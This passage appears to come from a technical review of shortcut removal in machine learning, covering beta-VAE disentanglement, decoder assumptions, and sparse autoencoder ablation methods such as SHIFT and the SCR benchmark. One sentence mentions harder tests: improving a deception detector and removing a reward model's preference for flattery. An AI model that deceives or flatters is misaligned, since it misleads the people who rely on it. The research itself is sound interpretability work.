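The accuracies in the table give little support to Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a high $\beta$ fails because colour and shape are correlated through the label and so cannot be disentangled. If that were the cause, colour should have leaked into the second part of the code and the classifier would have used it, raising its accuracy towards 90% under the training conditions and lowering it towards 10% on the reversed test. Following colour for just one image in ten, and shape for the rest, would produce a gap of 8 points between the two accuracies. The largest gap in the table is 1.7 points, at $\beta = 0.5$.

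Both accuracies instead fall towards 50%, the score of a classifier that has neither colour nor shape. The second part of the code has apparently lost the shape information. An identity that Locatello and colleagues use explains why a high $\beta$ would do this:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The last term, the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, encourages independence. But $\beta$ also multiplies $I(x;z)$, the information the code carries about the image. Some shape information may have moved to the first part of the code, where it lowers the classification loss, instead of disappearing. The second classifier's accuracies can't show whether it moved or disappeared, and they can't rule out a copy of colour too faint to affect a nearest-neighbour classifier.

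Pal and colleagues tested SITAR with the noise fixed at $\alpha = 1$ and varied $\beta$. Accuracy on the reversed test was about 10% at small values of $\beta$ and rose towards 75% once $\beta$ reached 1. They attribute the low accuracy to a small $\beta$ leaving colour spread over many coordinates, so no single coordinate correlates strongly with the label. This fits SITAR's penalty, which is weaker for a feature spread over more coordinates.

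A small $\beta$ also lets the encoder reduce the effect of the noise by enlarging the colour coordinate, with little added penalty. Below $\beta \approx 0.07$, the enlargement from ±1 to ±3 in the earlier example could lower the total loss even if colour had its own coordinate. Scaling the noise to each coordinate's standard deviation would remove this advantage and show which explanation is right.

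The two sets of results are compatible. Chroma-VAE uses a classifier to draw colour into one part of the code, so raising $\beta$ helps it little and loses information. SITAR needs colour in a few individual coordinates and a KL term strong enough to keep them small. Both methods work with $\beta$ at 1 or slightly above, and neither result shows that raising $\beta$ reliably separates correlated factors. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, raising it made disentanglement worse when the factors were correlated.

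### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels can identify the right rotation. Träuble and colleagues took VAEs trained without labels, found the two coordinates that best predicted the correlated factors, and fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the factors' true values. They replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation. With 10,000, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

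This method assumes that the mixture is confined to two coordinates and that a simple function can undo it. It also needs labels for the factors themselves, not just the class label, because a regression trained to predict the class label in the coloured digits would mostly recover colour. With true labels for shape and colour, the method could work, because all four combinations of the two occur. If shape and colour were completely correlated and the labels were clean, the two targets would be identical, and labelling more training images would not help.

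When every image has a label, a method can impose a stronger condition by requiring independence given the label, which earlier work proved sufficient for disentanglement in linear regression. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) studies the weakness noted earlier with red 7s and green 5s, where one label covers several types that are correlated with the shortcut. Enforcing independence then removes information about the type or the shortcut. The paper's method clusters the codes to find the types, then conditions on the clusters instead of the label. This raised accuracy by 7.8% on average over the best alternative on seven datasets, but information is still lost in the same way when a cluster mixes two correlated types.

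### Using known changes between images

Pairs of images that differ in a single factor can also distinguish a rotated code from a separate one. If only colour changes, only one coordinate of the separate code changes, but both coordinates of the rotated code, $u$ and $v$, change. Träuble and colleagues tested a method that compares the codes of such a pair, treats the coordinates that differ least as shared, and replaces their values in both codes with the average. The method does not need a label for the factor that changed. It often achieved a perfect disentanglement score, regardless of the strength of the correlation.

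The assumption is that each factor sometimes changes while the others stay fixed. Träuble and colleagues' pairs met it without breaking the correlation between size and viewing angle, because size could still vary slightly at a given angle. A shortcut with only two values cannot vary slightly. The coloured digits still include red and green examples of each shape, so suitable pairs exist if someone can match the handwriting. If colour and shape were completely correlated and the labels were clean, no such pairs would exist, and someone would have to create them by recolouring digits. Pairs that share a factor while everything else varies are not enough, because they still permit reference ambiguity.

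### Restricting the decoder

The third kind of assumption concerns how factors affect the image, and it places almost no restriction on how often they occur together. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, give several versions. In the strictest, no two factors affect the same pixel. If $g$ is the function that turns factors into an image, then for every pixel $n$ and any two factors $i \neq j$,

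$$\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial s_i}\,\frac{\partial g_n}{\partial s_j} = 0,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the factors. Suppose that $a$ controls the left half of an image and $b$ the right half. Changing $u$ alone alters both halves, and so does changing $v$, so the rotated code breaks the rule. Matthes and colleagues prove that a learned decoder that obeys the rule and reproduces the images must recover the true factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each. A factor may have several dimensions, provided that it doesn't itself split into parts that affect separate pixels. The factors can be correlated.

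Weaker versions allow some overlap between the pixels that different factors affect. One requires that no factor affect all the pixels that another does, and also limits the total number of effects. Another requires the correct factors to give the sparsest possible description of how the image changes. A third requires the image to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor.

The coloured digits violate all of these assumptions. Colour affects every inked pixel, including nearly all the pixels that change with the digit's slant. A coordinate that changes both colour and slant therefore affects no more pixels than one that changes colour alone, so sparsity cannot be used to distinguish them. The image is also not a sum, because the brightness of a red pixel is the amount of ink multiplied by the amount of red. Finally, the theory assumes that factors vary continuously, but the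 digits have only two colours.

Photographs of birds come closer, because the bird and the background mostly occupy different pixels. But the bird hides part of the background, and the strictest version and the sum both generally exclude partial occlusion. Matthes and colleagues tested a penalty on overlapping effects on artificial data. The penalty worked when the overlap was small, but training was more likely to settle on a poor solution as the overlap grew.

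Complete correlation causes a different problem. The proof first establishes separation for small changes around each image, then extends it along continuous paths through the possible combinations of factors. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, no such path connects the two groups, so a code could separate bird from background within each group and still represent the background differently in each.

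## Removing shortcut features with sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods so far train a code to exclude the shortcut or reserve part of the code for it in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead decomposes the activations of an existing network, without reference to any particular shortcut. Someone then finds the parts that carry the shortcut and switches them off. The method assumes that each input contains only a few of the many features the network can represent, but not that those features are independent.

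### The loss and the latents

Let $x$ be the vector of activations at one layer of the network. In its basic form, an SAE computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The coordinates of $h$ are called latents. An ordinary autoencoder limits information by using a short code, but an SAE has far more latents than $x$ has coordinates, often 8 to 64 times as many. The penalty on the sum of the latents keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. The number of active latents, called $L_0$, is typically 20 to 200.

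Each latent $h_i$ has its own direction $v_i$, a column of $W_D$, so the activation is a sum of separate contributions plus an error $\varepsilon(x)$:

$$x = \sum_i h_i v_i + b_D + \varepsilon(x).$$

The penalty also helps to distinguish separate codes from mixed ones, which the VAE's loss can't always do. Suppose two independent features each appear in 10% of inputs with strength 1, in perpendicular directions. With one latent per feature, the penalty averages 0.20. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises it to 0.27, because a single feature now activates two latents. But if the two features always appear together, merging them into one latent lowers the average penalty to 0.14.

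Whether an SAE can separate two features depends on how they occur together in its own training data, which for a language model is usually a large and varied collection of text. Even if every nurse in a classifier's training set is a woman, the SAE's training text will contain many women who are not nurses.

### Switching off a latent

Ablating latent $i$ means setting it to zero, which changes the activation from $x$ to $x - h_i v_i$. The rest of the network runs as before. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ reads this layer, ablation subtracts exactly $h_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$ from its score. This is the latent's whole contribution, so the classifier stops using the latent without retraining.

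Suppose a network represents red by the direction $(1, 0)$ and the digit 7 by $(0.6, 0.8)$. A red 7 has the activation $(1.6, 0.8)$. Ablating the red latent leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is the original representation of the 7. Simple linear erasure, which deletes everything along the red direction, would leave $(0, 0.8)$ and lose part of the 7. But if green has its own latent, we have to ablate that too, or the colour remains readable.

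### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use ablation to remove shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. Their method, SHIFT ("Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming"), has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
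4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data, using the edited activations.

Ablating every latent in turn would be slow, so for the first step Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of ablating a latent with value $a$ as $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$, where $m$ is the classifier's loss. One backward pass gives this estimate for every latent. Where the estimate is too rough, they average the gradient over ten values between zero and $a$.

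SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession were perfectly correlated. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifiers were linear and used activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The first step identified 67 influential latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant, based on the passages of text that activated each latent and the words it made the model more likely to produce. Many of the latents they judged irrelevant promoted words associated with women.

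In the next table, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male. A classifier that ignores gender scores 50%.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
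| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Ablating neurons | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The retrained classifiers nearly match those trained on balanced data. This is stronger evidence that gender was removed than the ablation result alone, because gender still predicted every label during retraining. If the edited activations had kept gender in an easily usable form, the new classifier could have learned to use it again. But Marks and colleagues did not train a probe for gender on the edited activations, so some gender information may remain.

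Ablating random latents had almost no effect. Ablating individual neurons worked much worse than SHIFT, even though Marks and colleagues used balanced, labelled data to choose the neurons. The neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession. The concept bottleneck classifies each biography by its similarity to a list of concepts and needs no SAE. On Gemma, it did better than the version of SHIFT that omits retraining.

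The information that separates gender from profession comes from the SAE's training text and from the person's judgement.

### Is the task too easy?

Critics of the experiment argue that Bias in Bios is too simple to show that SAEs are useful, because a few words carry much of the gender information. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia, gives 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. This matches SHIFT with retraining, without an SAE. The same deletion gives only 86.5% accuracy with the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

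SHIFT's success on Pythia also depends heavily on individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated latents belong to the SAE for the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the model processes any context. Ablating only those ten gives 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gives 84% accuracy but 58.5% in the worst group.

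Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) got similar results in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Accuracy was 59% without ablation, 88% when they ablated features from SAEs throughout the model, and 86% when they used only the embedding SAE. They also reached 90% with a single SAE of a newer design at a later layer, so good results don't require access to the embeddings.

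The critics say their results show that Bias in Bios, like any other simple dataset, is a poor place to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting pronouns is a simple edit, like converting the coloured digits to greyscale, and success on either task is little evidence that a method can remove shortcuts that no simple edit can. The critics suggest harder tests, such as making a deception detector more accurate or removing a reward model's preference for flattery.

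### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SHIFT needs a person to judge the latents, which makes it slow to use for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues automated it, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the result part of a standard set of tests. The Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on data where two features are completely correlated, such as male professors and female nurses.
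2. Train a probe for the unwanted feature, using its labels.
3. Rank the latents by how much they contribute to the probe's output, and ablate the top $n$.
4. Measure the first classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

A latent's contribution in the third step is

$$(v_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-}\big),$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights and the bracket is the difference in the latent's average value between texts with and without the feature. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

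$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted feature. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

The benchmark averages over four pairs of professions, where the other feature is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where the other feature is review sentiment. It uses labels to find the latents, so it tests whether the SAE isolates a known feature, not whether a person could discover an unknown one.

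The "unwanted" feature is sometimes profession rather than gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers on Gemma relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. In such cases the test ablates profession and measures the improvement in predicting gender. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) states the rule explicitly, ablating gender latents if the classifier is initially less accurate on profession than on gender, and profession latents otherwise. On the same model and the same two professions, Marks and colleagues' classifier relied mostly on gender, so which feature a classifier relies on depends on details of training.

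The score has more serious problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested it on artificial activations whose true features were known. With ten latents ablated, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted feature in only one or two latents, so most of the ten hold something else.

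The correlation between the score and how well an SAE recovered the true directions was +0.65 with ten latents ablated, but −0.64 with 500. On a real language model, the score for two of four SAEs fell as training continued, even with ten latents ablated. Chanin recommends against using the score.

### Aligned Training

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use the score to test a change to SAE training. Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector $v_i$, which adds it back to the activation. Standard training lets the two vectors point in unrelated directions. Brzozowski and Chung found that many latents have an inner product $e_i \cdot v_i$ near zero, and that these latents tend to be hard to interpret.

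If a single latent with no bias reconstructs an activation perfectly, then $x = (e \cdot x)\,v$. Since $x$ is a multiple of $v$, it follows that $e \cdot v = 1$. Aligned Training imposes this on every latent by learning a free vector $a_i$ and setting

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\, v_i .$$

Taking the inner product with $v_i$ gives 1 for any $a_i$. The constraint adds no settings to tune. It nearly eliminated "dead" latents, which never activate and made up about 20% of the latents in the smaller standard SAEs. It also made SAEs trained from different random seeds more alike, which matters if people will inspect their latents.

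The SCR results are mixed. On Pythia-160M, Aligned Training scored higher than standard training at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly higher up to about 110 active latents, and Aligned Training scored higher above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma-2-2B results are evidence against this, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective.

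The slight advantage for standard training may be noise. Chanin estimates that with ten latents ablated, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. Because the score also has other problems, the reduction in dead latents is better evidence for Aligned Training than its SCR results.

### Muting latents in image classifiers

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues apply the same idea to images in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They train an SAE on the activations that feed a classifier's final layer. They then use a few images labelled for the shortcut to compute each latent's correlation with the shortcut's presence, and set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero. The original final layer classifies the reconstruction without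 retraining.

They tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin images used to classify tumours as malignant or benign. Half of the benign images show a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last two columns show earlier methods that train on balanced data: deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the final layer, and group subsampling (SUBG).

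| Images and network | Original | Muted, 50 labels | Muted, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels | SUBG, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% |

Muting did best in three of the four cases, and its gain on ISIC with ResNet50 was very large. Additional labels helped the other methods more than they helped muting. For AlexNet on ISIC with 800 labels, DFR reached 66.1% and muting 58.9%. Each test group has only 100 images, so one image changes worst-group accuracy by one percentage point.

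The 50 labelled images all come from one class, such as benign tumours with and without a bandage. Because the label is constant, a latent that detects malignancy should not correlate with the bandage in these images. It would in the full training set, where bandages are much rarer among malignant tumours. The 100-label version avoids this correlation by using equal numbers of images from all four groups.

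Accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet50 rose sharply as muting began, then stayed level until more than 70% of the latents were muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and core features are stably separated. It could also mean that most latents hardly affect this classifier, so muting them would do no harm whatever they represent.

Unlike the language-model SAEs, these SAEs learn from the classifier's own training images. Because most birds in Waterbirds appear on the matching background, the sparsity penalty somewhat favors encoding bird and background together. If every bird appeared on its matching background, one latent could encode both, and muting it would also remove information about the bird.

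### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, SAEs for one type of activation explained 73% to 86% of the variance. The method can either discard the remaining error $\varepsilon(x)$ or add it back after the ablation.

Discarding the SAE's reconstruction error can damage the network. When Marks and colleagues traced how their language models match verbs to subjects, removing the errors from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, while removing errors elsewhere did less harm. Ahsan and colleagues pass only the reconstruction to the classifier, so the final layer loses whatever the SAE missed. Their comparison with the original network therefore combines the effects of muting and reconstruction, although the sharp rise as muting began suggests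 that muting accounts for most of the gain.

Adding the error back, as the SCR test does, avoids this damage but also restores any part of the shortcut that the SAE failed to capture. For example, a colour signal of ±0.1 in activations with a total variance of 25 accounts for only 0.04% of the variance, so an SAE could omit it with almost no increase in its loss. A classifier trained on the edited activations could still give that signal a large weight, as with the faint copies in Chroma-VAE.

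### Features split over several latents

A shortcut may also be spread over more latents than researchers ablate. Larger SAEs tend to divide a general feature into narrower ones, a tendency called feature splitting. For example, a larger SAE might have separate latents for "she", for "Mrs" and for women's first names instead of one latent for "female". Chanin's measurements for two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B fit this pattern. The table gives the SAEs' SCR scores, averaged over five runs.

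| Latents ablated | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The larger SAE scores much lower when few latents are ablated, perhaps because each of its latents holds a smaller piece of the feature. Ablating more latents removes more of the unwanted feature but eventually starts to remove the wanted one. At the best setting, ablation achieves only 41% of the possible improvement.

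Karvonen and colleagues found the same decline with size for most of the designs in *SAEBench*. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at several levels at once. It had the best SCR scores and generally improved with size, although it reconstructed the activations slightly less well than some other designs.

The sparsity penalty encourages a related problem called feature absorption. Any input that activates a latent for "actress" should also activate one for "female", but the penalty is lower if the "female" latent stays off for actresses and the "actress" latent carries both meanings. Ablating the "female" latent then leaves the gender of actresses in the code, and ablating the "actress" latent to remove it also removes their profession. The inputs a latent misses can be arbitrary. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a latent for words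 starting with S responds to only 95% of them. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes absorption to words that often occur together and proposes disrupting those patterns during training.

A comparison with a simpler method raises doubts about how much the latents themselves contribute. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) removed unwanted information from text embeddings using either directions chosen from an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. When both methods changed the embeddings by a similar amount, a linear probe could recover less of the unwanted information after PCA, on average. The PCA embeddings were less useful than the SAE embeddings on three of six tests, about equally useful on two and more useful on one. As in the earlier tests of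 LEACE, nonlinear probes could still recover much of the unwanted information.
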